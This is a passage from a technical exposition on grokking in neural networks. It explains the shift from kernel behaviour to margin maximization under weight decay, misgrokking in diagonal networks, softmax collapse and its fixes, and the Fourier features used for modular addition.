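Dividing this by $\lambda$ gives the first KKT condition, in which the weights are a combination of the gradients of the margins. The multipliers are proportional to $e^{-q_i}$, so the examples with the smallest margins dominate. The second condition requires all the other examples to have multiplier zero, which holds only in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. If an example's normalized margin exceeds the smallest one by $g$, its multiplier is smaller by the factor $e^{-g\|\theta\|^L}$, which vanishes because $\|\theta\|$ grows without bound in that limit. In the two-weight network with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$,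 $\|\theta\|^2$ is about 18, so an example with a normalized margin 0.1 above the smallest would still have a multiplier about 16% as large as the hardest example's.

The theorem guarantees suitable moments inside the window. It does not say that the weights stay near the KKT point afterwards.

### In what sense the switch is sharp

At time $(1-c)\,t_g$ the network makes the predictions of the kernel classifier, and before $(1+c)\,t_g$ it comes close to a KKT point of the margin problem. Since $c$ can be any positive constant, the window between these times can be an arbitrarily small fraction of $t_g$. Hu, one of Lyu's co-authors, states the two results at $0.999\,t_g$ and $1.001\,t_g$ in the talk *Toward Demystifying Grokking*.

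This kind of sharpness is relative to the waiting time. If $t_g$ is ten million steps and $c = 0.1$, the window runs from nine to eleven million steps, which is slow in absolute terms. Plots of grokking usually have a logarithmic time axis, which makes the change look abrupt. Test accuracy jumps sharply only if the kernel classifier predicts badly and the late solution predicts well. The theorems do not determine whether either condition holds.

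Other causes of delayed generalization give a more gradual switch. Lyu and colleagues found that the network for modular addition also generalizes without weight decay, but only after vastly longer training. They also discuss an earlier result on diagonal linear networks trained with random noise added to the labels. With learning rate $\eta$, such a network is still at its poor early solution after about $\eta^{-a}$ steps for any $a$ between 1 and 2, and generalizes only after a large multiple of $\eta^{-2}$ steps. That result gives the exponent of the switching time, while the theorems for weight decay give the time itself, up to a factor arbitrarily close to 1.

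Convergence to this limit is slow, however. With $\alpha = 100$, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and $L = 2$, and leaving out the unknown $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}$, the main term $\log\alpha$ is 4.6 and the correction $\frac12\log\log\frac1\lambda$ is 1.1, so the switch comes about a quarter earlier than the simple law gives. If $\lambda = \alpha^{-2}$, the correction falls below 10% of the main term only when $\alpha$ exceeds roughly 60 million. Hu's figures of 0.999 and 1.001 illustrate the limit, and a real training run should not be expected to match them that precisely.

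### Changing α and λ in modular addition

The correction depends on $\lambda$ and not on $\alpha$, so it cancels when one compares two runs that differ only in their starting scale. In the run on addition mod 97, with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and learning rate 0.002, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 100 should add

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\lambda} = \frac{4.605}{10^{-4}} \approx 46{,}000$$

units of continuous time. One step covers 0.002 units, so this is about $2.3\times10^7$ steps, on top of the roughly $10^7$ that the network needs with standard weights. Each doubling of $\alpha$ should add about 3.5 million steps. Halving $\lambda$ should double the whole wait, apart from the slowly varying correction.

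Taken literally, the simple law gives no wait for $\alpha = 1$, since $\log 1 = 0$. But $\alpha$ only multiplies the weights of the standard initialization, which already have a considerable norm. The observed wait of about $10^7$ steps is $2/\lambda$ in continuous time, long enough for decay alone to shrink the weights by a factor of 7.4. The law therefore describes differences between runs better than the length of any single run.

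Lyu and colleagues tested both dependencies on this task. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 100 delayed the jump in test accuracy. The second layer $W_2$ started at zero in these runs, so at initialization small changes to the first layer have no effect on the output, and the only nonzero NTK features are the values of the 1,024 hidden units. The kernel phase then amounts to training a linear classifier on random ReLU features. The jump also came later when they lowered the weight decay $\lambda$, and earlier when they raised it.

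These results agree with the law in direction. Lyu and colleagues did not fit the measured delays to $\frac1\lambda\log\alpha$, so the experiments do not show that the delay grows logarithmically in $\alpha$ rather than as some other increasing function. Any account in which the norm has to fall before the network generalizes would also predict both trends.

Raising $\lambda$ shortens the delay only up to a point. Above a fairly small value of $\lambda$, training accuracy in these runs eventually collapsed. The two-weight network fails in the same way. The minimum of $e^{-r^2} + \lambda r^2$ is at $r^2 = \log(1/\lambda)$ when $\lambda$ is below 1, but for larger $\lambda$ it is at $r = 0$, where the network outputs zero. Weights that start large fit the example at first and stop fitting it only as they shrink, which matches the late collapse in the experiments. The threshold is high in the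 toy network because the weights have to fit only one example. With 97 possible answers, thousands of examples share the same weights, and the average margin per unit of squared norm is much smaller, so a far lower threshold is plausible.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained small networks on modular addition with AdamW and measured the weight norm at the moment of generalization. With decay strength 3, varying the learning rate tenfold changed the time to generalization sevenfold, but changed the norm at that time by less than 1%. The law $t_g = \frac1\lambda\log\alpha$ corresponds to $\frac{\log\alpha}{\eta\lambda}$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, so it would give a tenfold change in time. The norm at generalization rose from 49 to 55 to 63 as the decay strength fell from 3 to 1 to 0.3, and a threshold of order $(\log\frac1\lambda)^{1/L}$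 also rises as $\lambda$ falls. This comparison is loose, because $\log\frac1\lambda$ is zero or negative for the two larger values and AdamW is not gradient flow. Truong and colleagues also found that networks held above this norm still generalized, only later, so the weights do not have to reach it for the network to generalize.

### Two margins in one network

The diagonal linear network, with every $u_k$ and $v_k$ starting at $\alpha$, is simple enough to show how both phases follow from a single set of equations. It is a linear classifier in $x$ with coefficients $w_k = u_k^2 - v_k^2$, but the squares matter because training and weight decay act on $u$ and $v$ rather than directly on $w$.

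Let $g_k$ be the derivative of the training loss with respect to $w_k$. Gradient flow with weight decay is then

$$\dot u_k = -2g_k u_k - \lambda u_k, \qquad \dot v_k = 2g_k v_k - \lambda v_k .$$

In the product $u_k v_k$ the terms with $g_k$ cancel, so whatever the data are,

$$u_k v_k = \alpha^2 e^{-2\lambda t} = s^2 .$$

Since $(u_k^2+v_k^2)^2 = (u_k^2 - v_k^2)^2 + 4u_k^2v_k^2$, the squared norm of the weights follows from the coefficients and the shrinking scale alone:

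$$\|\theta\|^2 = \sum_k \sqrt{w_k^2 + 4s^4}.$$

Weight decay penalizes this quantity. While $s^2$ is much larger than the coefficients, each term is close to $2s^2 + w_k^2/(4s^2)$, so the penalty on $w$ is a sum of squares. Once $s^2$ is much smaller than a coefficient, its term is close to $|w_k|$, and the penalty is a sum of absolute values.

When $s = 10$, a coefficient of 1 adds 0.0025 to the squared norm and a coefficient of 2 adds 0.01, four times as much, so the penalty is nearly quadratic. When $s = 0.1$, they add about 0.98 and 1.98, a ratio of about 2, so the penalty is close to the absolute value. A quadratic penalty is smallest when a given total is spread over many small coefficients. An absolute-value penalty removes that advantage and favors the few coefficients that increase the margin most.

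The theorems show that, in the limit, $w$ has the direction of the classifier with the largest $L^2$ (Euclidean) margin in the early phase, and that by time $\frac{1+c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$ the weights reach the direction of a KKT point for minimizing $\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2$ at margin 1. The global optimum of that problem gives the classifier with the largest $L^1$ margin, which uses the sum of absolute values $\|w\|_1$ in place of the Euclidean norm.

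Theorem 3.5 does not guarantee the global optimum even here, because solutions with some coefficients stuck at zero can also be KKT points. Gradient flow seems likely to leave these points, since one of $u_k$ and $v_k$ grows whenever $2|g_k|$ exceeds $\lambda$. Lyu and colleagues think existing analyses of diagonal networks without weight decay could be adapted to prove global optimality, but they do not give a proof.

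### Learning a rule that uses three of 100,000 coordinates

In the run where the early phase failed on new inputs, Lyu and colleagues trained on $n = 256$ examples, each with $d = 100{,}000$ random entries of $\pm1$. The label was the sign of a sum of $k = 3$ coordinates, each multiplied by a randomly chosen sign. They set the weight decay to $\lambda = 0.001$ and the initial weight norm to 128. With further training, the network went through a sharp transition and reached 100% test accuracy.

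The initial norm of 128 is spread over 200,000 weights, so each starts at only about 0.29. The network still starts well inside the kernel regime, even though $\alpha$ is below 1, because $2s^2$ starts at 0.16, which is far larger than the coefficients of the early classifier. Random sign vectors in 100,000 dimensions are almost orthogonal, so the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ already classifies every training input correctly, and the classifier with the largest $L^2$ margin is close to a multiple of it. This classifier reaches a margin of about 7 with coefficients of only about 0.001.

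A rough calculation for random signs shows why the two phases end up with such different classifiers:

| Classifier | $L^2$ margin | $L^1$ margin | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the training inputs times their labels | about 20 | about 0.08 | 51 to 52% |
| True rule on three coordinates | 0.58 | 0.33 | 100% |

The sum of the training inputs has an $L^2$ margin more than thirty times that of the true rule, so maximizing this margin favors memorizing. The sum classifies new inputs poorly because its three useful coefficients are each about 8 times the typical size of the other 99,997, whose combined random contribution outweighs theirs. The true rule's $L^1$ margin is about four times that of the sum. All the training labels are correct throughout, and the classifier with the larger margin changes because the margin is divided by a different norm.

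Lyu and colleagues also derive how many examples each kind of classifier needs. For odd $k$, the true rule with coefficients $\pm1$ gives every input a score of at least 1 in absolute value, so its $L^2$ margin is at least $1/\sqrt k$ and its $L^1$ margin at least $1/k$. The classifier with the largest margin on the training set must do at least as well there. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, standard bounds then limit the test error to

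$$4\sqrt{\frac{kd}{n}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\epsilon)}{2n}} \ \text{ for } L^2, \qquad 4k\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2d)}{n}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\epsilon)}{2n}} \ \text{ for } L^1 .$$

The $L^2$ bound depends on the dimension through the Euclidean length of an input, $\sqrt d$. The $L^1$ bound depends on it only logarithmically, because no entry of an input exceeds 1 in absolute value. On the order of $kd$ examples therefore suffice for the early classifier, and on the order of $k^2\log d$ for the late one.

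With $d = 100{,}000$ and $k = 3$, the first term drops below 1 only after 4.8 million examples for $L^2$ and about 3,500 for $L^1$. At $n = 256$ both bounds exceed 1, so they allow any error rate. They explain why the $L^1$ classifier should need far less data, but not the 100% test accuracy in this run. An upper bound also doesn't prove that the early classifier must fail with fewer examples. The evidence for that is the experiment and the calculation above, in which the useful coefficients disappear in the noise.

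### Misgrokking

With different data, the same switch destroys a good solution. Lyu and colleagues drew a random unit vector $w^*$ and labelled normally distributed points $z$ by the side of the plane $\langle z, w^*\rangle = 0$ on which they fall. They then pushed every point a further 12.5 units away from that plane:

$$x = z + \tfrac{25}{2}\,y\,w^*, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}\langle z, w^*\rangle .$$

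With 32 such examples, the diagonal network reached 100% test accuracy early in training, but after much longer training its accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes. The paper calls this drop misgrokking.

The early classifier suits these data because all the examples share the push along $w^*$. Summing the 32 inputs times their labels adds up 32 copies of $12.5\,w^*$, while the random parts partly cancel. The $L^1$ margin favors classifiers with a few large coefficients, which a random $w^*$ does not have. In 100,000 dimensions, a random $w^*$ has an $L^1$ margin of only about 0.05, and the push moves a typical coordinate by about 0.04 against random variation of size 1. Among so many coordinates, some happen to separate 32 examples well. A sparse classifier built on them can have a much larger $L^1$ margin than the true rule and still be nearly useless on new points.

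In both experiments the late phase favors a larger normalized margin $q_{\min}/\|\theta\|^2$, and training accuracy does not predict whether test accuracy will rise or fall. A growing margin improves test accuracy only when the norm that defines the margin suits the data. In these networks that norm comes from writing each coefficient as a difference of squares, and the same weight decay favors different functions in other architectures. For modular addition, one therefore has to work out which functions a small weight norm favors in the network being studied.

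Misgrokking is also hard to reconcile with the view that a smaller weight norm by itself improves generalization. It fits easily with the account based on two implicit biases, in which the second bias need not generalize better than the first.

### What separates the theorem from the addition run

Theorem 3.5 holds in the limit where $\alpha$ goes to infinity and $\lambda$ goes to zero together. Later proofs do not need large initial weights but add other conditions. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, the initial weights are fixed and only $\lambda$ goes to zero, so the slow drift towards smaller norm begins at times of order $1/\lambda$, with no factor $\log\alpha$. But the proof requires the weights to stay bounded when trained without decay. This excludes classification problems that the network can separate perfectly, such as addition mod 97 with cross-entropy loss, because there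 the weights grow forever. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) similarly proves that training after memorization minimizes the weight norm among zero-loss solutions, in the limit of infinitesimal learning rate and decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) treats discrete training steps and also obtains a delay that is logarithmic in a ratio of norms.

The theorem also requires the network to be twice continuously differentiable in its weights, which rules out ReLU. This is probably the easiest of the gaps to close. Lyu and colleagues wrote on a conference poster that they assumed smoothness only for simplicity and that the proof should extend to non-smooth networks. The natural tool is generalized gradients, which Lyu and Li had already used to analyse margins in ReLU networks.

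The gap between a KKT point and the maximum margin is more serious. For modular addition, Lyu and colleagues do not show that gradient flow reaches a KKT point with a large margin, or describe the KKT points it can reach. Getting from the theorem to test accuracy would require both, and the diagonal networks show that reaching the late phase is not enough. Hu lists grokking in transformers and on modular arithmetic among the open questions at the end of the talk. For addition mod 97, the evidence that the late solution generalizes still comes from the experiment itself, in which test accuracy goes to 100%.

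## Margin growth without weight decay

Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss keeps raising the normalized margin after the network has learned every training example, even without weight decay. The loss on an example with margin $q$ behaves like $e^{-q}$, which shrinks but never reaches zero, so some gradient always remains. With two classes and the exponential loss, and with $\mathcal{L}$ as the sum of the losses over the training examples, the descent direction is

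$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_n e^{-q_n(\theta)}\,\nabla q_n(\theta).$$

As in the balance with weight decay, the examples with the smallest margins dominate. An example with margin 5 counts about 150 times as much as one with margin 10, and about 22,000 times as much once weight growth has doubled both margins.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2018) proved that if some linear classifier gets every training example right, full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) sends the norm of the weights to infinity, while their direction converges to the classifier with the largest $L^2$ margin. Lyu and Li note that minimizing the loss plus weight decay gives the same direction in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. For a linear model, then, weight decay affects how long training takes to reach this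 direction but not the direction itself.

### The smoothed normalized margin

Lyu and Li extended this result to homogeneous networks. Their theorem covers ReLU networks under gradient flow, and smooth networks under gradient descent with small enough steps. It requires the loss $\mathcal{L}$ to fall below 1 at some time $t_0$, but it does not require large starting weights. Every term $e^{-q_n}$ is below 1 at that time, so the network classifies every example correctly.

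The normalized margin itself can dip for short periods during training. Lyu and Li therefore track a smoothed version, which replaces the smallest margin by a quantity computed from the loss:

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\log\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}(\theta)}}{\|\theta\|^L}, \qquad \bar\gamma - \frac{\log N}{\|\theta\|^L} \le \tilde\gamma \le \bar\gamma ,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. After $t_0$, $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases, and it rises whenever the direction of the weights changes. The loss goes to zero and the norm to infinity, so the gap between $\tilde\gamma$ and the normalized margin $\bar\gamma$ closes. Every limit point of the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem. With 3,764 training examples, $\log N$ is 8.2, so the two margins are only guaranteed to be close once the raw margin is well above 8.

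The proof splits the motion of the weights into a part along $\theta$, which changes only the norm $\rho = \|\theta\|$, and a part perpendicular to it, which changes only the direction $\hat\theta$. Homogeneity gives $\langle\theta, \nabla q_n\rangle = L q_n$. The growth of the norm is therefore

$$\rho\dot\rho = L\sum_n e^{-q_n}q_n \ \ge\ L\,\mathcal{L}\log\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}},$$

because every $q_n$ is at least $\log\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}}$. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate $\dot\rho^2 + \rho^2\|\dot{\hat\theta}\|^2$. Combining the two gives

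$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma \ \ge\ \frac{L\rho}{\dot\rho}\,\|\dot{\hat\theta}\|^2 \ \ge\ 0 .$$

The inequality guarantees a gain in $\tilde\gamma$ only when the direction of the weights changes. Since $\tilde\gamma$ cannot exceed the largest possible normalized margin, the direction must eventually change very slowly relative to the norm. Lyu and Li show that the weights are then close to a KKT point.

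They also show that, for smooth networks, the limit direction is the maximum-margin kernel classifier on the features $\nabla f(\theta; x)$ computed at the limit itself. In the early phase that Lyu and colleagues analysed, training instead maximizes the margin over the features of the starting weights. However, poor KKT points are also maximum-margin classifiers on their own features. In the earlier example with $f = u_1^2x_1 + u_2^2x_2$, the weights $(1, 0)$ have this property, although another direction has twice the normalized margin.

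### Why convergence takes exponentially long

A linear classifier with a single training example is enough to show the speed. Let the input be $(1, 0)$ with label $+1$, and start the weights at $(0, 10)$. With the exponential loss, the first weight follows

$$\dot w_1 = e^{-w_1}, \qquad w_1(t) = \log(1+t),$$

while the second gets no gradient and stays at 10. The normalized margin is $w_1/\sqrt{w_1^2 + 100}$, and its maximum is 1. It reaches 0.71 at about $t = 22{,}000$, but 0.99 only at about $t = 3\times10^{30}$. The starting weights also determine how long the classifier gets new inputs wrong. The maximum-margin classifier gives $(1, -1)$ a positive label, but the trained one does so only after $t = 22{,}000$. If the second weight starts at 20, this takes until about $t = 5\times10^8$.

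Lyu and Li prove matching rates for homogeneous networks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{t(\log t)^{2-2/L}}\right), \qquad \|\theta\| = \Theta\big((\log t)^{1/L}\big).$$

In convolutional networks trained on MNIST with a constant learning rate, the normalized margin grew slowly, reaching about $1.8\times10^{-4}$ after 10,000 passes over the data. When the learning rate was raised as the loss fell, the margin reached about $1.2\times10^{-3}$. The margin also grew in a network with bias terms, which the theorem does not cover.

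Without weight decay, the time a diagonal linear network takes to start preferring a few large coefficients grows exponentially with the square of the starting scale $\alpha$. When $\lambda = 0$, the product $u_kv_k$ stays at $\alpha^2$, and the preference appears only once those coefficients exceed about $2\alpha^2$. For the rule on three coordinates with coefficients of $\pm c$, the margin is $c$, which grows roughly like $\log t$. With $\alpha = 10$, $c$ has to pass about 200, which takes on the order of $e^{200}$, or $10^{87}$, units of time. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the estimated wait, $\frac1\lambda\log\alpha$, is about 23,000 units.

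### Modular addition with the decay switched off

Lyu and colleagues tested this on addition mod 97, using the same ReLU network and 40% training split as in their main run but setting $\lambda = 0$. They used full-batch gradient descent with steps small enough to stay close to gradient flow, so that noise from large steps would not add its own bias.

A constant learning rate would make too little progress, so they used $\eta/\mathcal{L}(\theta(t))$ with a constant $\eta$. If the loss falls like $1/t$, one such step covers about $\eta t$ units of time, so $t$ grows by a constant factor per step. In a network of degree 2, the loss falls slightly faster, so the factor grows during training. They recovered the continuous time by adding up the learning rates.

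Without weight decay, training accuracy converged quickly, but test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% only as $t$ went from $10^{100}$ to $10^{10{,}000}$. With weight decay of $10^{-4}$, the jump came after about $10^7$ steps, or 20,000 units of time. At that run's learning rate of 0.002, the rise without decay would not begin until about $5\times10^{102}$ steps.

Gradient flow therefore finds a solution that generalizes without an explicit penalty, as the margin account requires. But accuracy rises gradually even on a logarithmic time axis, because the exponent of $t$ has to grow a hundredfold during the rise. Margin growth alone cannot produce the sharp jump after $10^7$ steps, so weight decay was essential to the timing in that run.

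These times apply to gradient flow, not to every optimizer. Power and colleagues' run on division mod 97 generalized without weight decay in about a million steps. They used Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its size, so its steps need not shrink as the loss does. This speeds up training much as the learning rate $\eta/\mathcal{L}$ does, though Adam may also favour a margin in a different norm.

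### When rounding error stops the growth

By $t = 10^{100}$ the loss is so small that the margin must be above 200, but standard software fails long before that. It computes the cross-entropy loss from the sum $1 + e^{-m}$, where 1 is the contribution of the correct answer and $e^{-m}$ is the combined contribution of the wrong ones. Here $m$, which is close to the margin, is the correct score minus the log of the summed exponentials of the other scores. Float32, the usual 32-bit format, keeps about seven decimal digits, so once $e^{-m}$ is small enough the sum rounds to exactly 1. The computed loss and its gradient with respect to the correct score are then both zero.

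Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, 2025) called this failure softmax collapse, after the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, 2026) give the lead at which it begins in three number formats. The last column applies the one-example formula $w_1 = \log(1+t)$ to each value.

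| Number format | Lead at which collapse begins | Time for gradient flow to get there |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | about 240 |
| float32 | 16.6 | about $2\times10^7$ |
| float64 | 36.7 | about $9\times10^{15}$ |

Prieto and colleagues showed that collapse, as well as slow convergence, stops generalization in practice. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition mod 113, using AdamW without weight decay. With 40% of the pairs for training, test accuracy did not change. With larger training sets, it rose until collapse set in, and it stopped rising earlier in float32 than in float64.

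Two further experiments support a causal reading. In the first, setting the gradients of the correct answers to zero by hand from epoch 6,000 stopped learning in much the same way in a network that was on its way to generalizing. In the second, plain stochastic gradient descent replaced AdamW, with the learning rate divided by the gradient norm, and collapse again ended the progress. With a constant learning rate, plain gradient descent has a further problem, because as the gradients shrink, more and more updates become too small to change a 32-bit weight.

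Their remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential inside softmax by a function that grows only linearly:

$$\text{StableMax}(z)_i = \frac{s(z_i)}{\sum_j s(z_j)}, \qquad s(z) = \begin{cases} z+1 & z \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1-z} & z < 0.\end{cases}$$

The same network then grokked when trained on 40% of the pairs mod 113 without weight decay, while its weight norm increased substantially. Its output weights had the sparse Fourier structure known from networks trained with weight decay, though Prieto and colleagues call this a superficial check. Kumar and colleagues had already seen grokking with a rising norm, but under squared loss.

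Besides avoiding rounding, StableMax removes the exponential slowdown in margin growth. Suppose a single weight $r$ gives the correct answer a score of $r$ and the only wrong answer a score of $-r$. With softmax cross-entropy, the loss is about $e^{-2r}$, and gradient flow takes about $10^{86}$ units of time to raise $r$ to 100. With StableMax, the loss is about $1/r^2$, so $r$ grows like $(8t)^{1/4}$ and reaches 100 at about $t = 10^7$.

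This change takes the experiment outside Lyu and Li's theorem, which requires a loss with an exponential tail. With a tail like $1/r^2$, the hardest examples do not dominate the loss as the weights grow. Suppose one example has scores of $\pm1$ and another $\pm2$, and both are multiplied by the same large factor. The first then has about four times the loss of the second, however large the factor, whereas under cross-entropy the ratio grows without limit. So the StableMax experiment shows that a network can grok without weight decay, but not that it does so by maximizing its smallest margin.

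Barron and colleagues' repair is a cleaner test because it keeps the cross-entropy loss. They rewrote the calculation so that it never has to recover $e^{-m}$ after adding it to 1. On $a^2 + b^2$ mod 97, with Adam and no weight decay, test accuracy rose to 61% in step under the standard and repaired losses. The margin reached 16.6 at around step 1,250, and with the standard loss a spike in the training loss cut test accuracy to 23%. With the repaired loss, accuracy rose smoothly to 85%. Margins kept growing without weight decay, but these are raw margins, which can grow through scaling up the weights alone.

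With weight decay, the lead levelled off at about $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that Adam adds to the gradient's size before dividing by it. At the default $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ this is 18.4, just above the float32 threshold, so even a run with weight decay can collapse. Lyu and colleagues used plain gradient descent, which reaches a different balance with weight decay. In the two-weight network with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the margin settles at 9.2, which is safe in float32, so rounding need not play any part in their sharp transition.

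Other work from 2026 shows that collapse can also speed up generalization. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak and co-workers, 2022) described repeated loss spikes during long training with Adam, often together with jumps in test accuracy. *Grokking or Glitching* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced these spikes to collapse. When the gradient of the correct score rounds to zero, the gradients of the wrong scores remain, so the gradients no longer sum to zero and the output weights drift. The average output weight vector and the average input to that layer then amplify each other until some examples fall back below the threshold. Their gradients suddenly return, and Adam takes a huge step because it has seen only tiny gradients for a long time. Calculating only the loss in float64 removed the spikes. In the paper's runs on modular division, each spike coincided with a step up in test accuracy.

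*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking* (2026) compares float32 and float64 on a task with $p = 59$, with the weight norm held fixed. At a norm of 62, neither run collapsed, and both grokked after about 12,000 steps. At 68, the float32 run had a collapse rate of 31% and grokked at about 25,000 steps, while the float64 run had not grokked by 60,000 steps.

Generalization without weight decay in float32 is weak evidence for implicit margin maximization unless the experiment rules out rounding effects. Liu, Cao and colleagues found that the norm grows much more slowly once they remove the feedback between the output weights and their inputs. This feedback helps explain why the norm grows faster in practice than the logarithmic rate in the theorem.

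### Removing the scaling direction

Collapse requires large scores, and Prieto and colleagues explain why training produces them. In a homogeneous network that gets every training example right, multiplying the weights by a number above 1 lowers the loss without changing any prediction. They call this naive loss minimization. Soon after their networks fit the training data, the updates pointed largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. They argue that this scaling delays generalization and leads to collapse.

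They tested the claim with ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad"), which removes the part of the gradient that lies along the weights:

$$\theta \ \leftarrow\ \theta - \eta\,\big(g - \langle g, \hat\theta\rangle\,\hat\theta\big), \qquad g = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta), \quad \hat\theta = \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

A small step of this kind still lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero or parallel to the weight vector. On subtraction mod 113, a one-layer transformer trained with the ⊥Grad version of gradient descent reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On addition mod 113, ⊥Grad beat even AdamW with the best weight decay Prieto and colleagues found, and its training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time. At that weight decay, AdamW still fitted the training data before it generalized, and at the strongest decay they tried, the network no longer generalized fully.

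These results fit the margin account well. Lyu and Li's proof already separates scaling from changes of direction, and scaling leaves the normalized margin unchanged. Under gradient flow, ⊥Grad holds the norm fixed. The denominator of $\tilde\gamma = \log\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}}/\|\theta\|^L$ is then constant, so any fall in the loss raises the smoothed margin. Where ⊥Grad comes to rest with a non-zero gradient, that gradient lies along the weights:

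$$\sum_n e^{-q_n}\,\nabla q_n = c\,\theta \quad\text{for some number } c .$$

If $c$ is positive, this is the same balance that weight decay reaches, and it is the first KKT condition of the margin problem. The second condition holds only approximately, because at a fixed norm the easier examples still have some influence. Prieto and colleagues describe collapse as ending the margin maximization that Lyu and Li proved. But they report no normalized margins, so their experiments do not show whether the networks that generalized had large ones.

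Prieto and colleagues' explanation of the delay competes more directly with the kernel account. They attribute it to training scaling up the weights, an easy way to lower the loss, until the weight decay penalty outweighs the gain. In the kernel account of Lyu and colleagues, the delay occurs because large weights let the network fit the data with its starting features until weight decay shrinks the weights. Stronger weight decay shortens the delay on both accounts. The two mechanisms may also reinforce each other, since with larger weights, a smaller change of direction is enough to fit the data.

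Prieto and colleagues also varied a factor $\alpha$ that multiplies the scores. In a shallow network with squared loss, $\alpha$ controlled the grokking delay, as the kernel account predicts. In networks trained with cross-entropy and no regularization, $\alpha$ affected how soon the network fitted the data, but no value produced grokking. On MNIST with the starting weights multiplied by 100, the share of collapsed examples approached 100% from the beginning, and test accuracy jumped only after weight decay had reduced that share. The kernel theory does not predict this because it assumes exact arithmetic.

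Very large starting weights would help separate the two accounts. With $\alpha = 100$ in a network of degree 2, the output is multiplied by 10,000. Weight decay gradually removes this factor, while ⊥Grad keeps it. If the kernel account is right, ⊥Grad with plain gradient descent should fit the data early and keep its starting features, even with a loss calculated without rounding error. If scaling during training is the main cause of the delay, ⊥Grad should still generalize promptly.

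## Why maximum-margin networks add numbers with Fourier features

Weight decay and long training both tend to raise the normalized margin. Whether a larger margin helps with unseen pairs depends on how a network with a large margin arrives at its answers, and for modular addition it does so with cosine waves. Cosines suit this task because of an identity. For a prime $p$ and any whole number $k$ from 1 to $p-1$,

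$$(a+b) \bmod p \;=\; \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p},$$

where the right-hand side stands for the answer $c$ with the largest cosine. The cosine equals 1 only when $k(a+b-c)$ is a multiple of $p$. Since $p$ is prime and does not divide $k$, that happens only for the correct $c$. Take $60+50$ mod 97 with $k=1$. The correct answer is 13, and $60+50-13=97$ is one full turn of the circle, so the cosine is 1. The answers 12 and 14 both give 0.9979.

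With a single frequency $k$, the correct answer leads by only 0.0021. Another $k$ gives the same lead but has different closest wrong answers, so it helps to add up the cosines of several frequencies. They all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel at the others. There are 48 different frequencies mod 97, because $k$ and $97-k$ give the same cosine. With all 48, the cosines sum to 48 at the correct answer and exactly $-\frac12$ at every wrong answer.

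### Cosines inside a trained transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this calculation inside a network that had grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs mod 113 with AdamW and strong weight decay, and it generalized after about 10,000 passes over the data. The trained network turns each number $a$ into the values $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$, for five frequencies: $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and 52. Its middle layers multiply such values to get the cosine of the sum,

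$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and the sine in a similar way. The output layer turns these into $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ for every answer $c$ and adds up the five frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account on the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything but the five lowered it by 70%. Most hidden units also worked with one frequency each. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic function of sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

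These experiments show what the network computes but not why training led to that computation, since many other networks also add every pair correctly. Morwani and colleagues derive the cosines for a simpler network from margin maximization alone.

### The quadratic network and its norm

Their network has one hidden layer with squared units. A neuron here means a hidden unit together with all its weights: a vector $u$ with one entry per value of $a$, a vector $v$ with one entry per value of $b$, and a vector $w$ with one entry per answer. With $m$ neurons, the score of answer $c$ is

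$$f(\theta; a, b)[c] = \sum_{i=1}^m (u_{i,a} + v_{i,b})^2\, w_{i,c}.$$

The square contains the term $2u_a v_b$, and the transformer combines $a$ and $b$ with the same kind of product. The network is homogeneous of degree 3 because each term in its output multiplies two input weights by one output weight.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, had already given cosine weights with which such a network adds mod $p$. His neurons have random phases (a phase is the position at which a wave starts), and the unwanted terms cancel better as the network gets wider. Morwani and colleagues prove the stronger result that a network with the largest margin has only cosine neurons.

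Their result depends on the norm that defines the normalized margin. They use the $L_{2,3}$ norm,

$$\|\theta\|_{2,3} = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^m \|\omega_i\|^3\Big)^{1/3},$$

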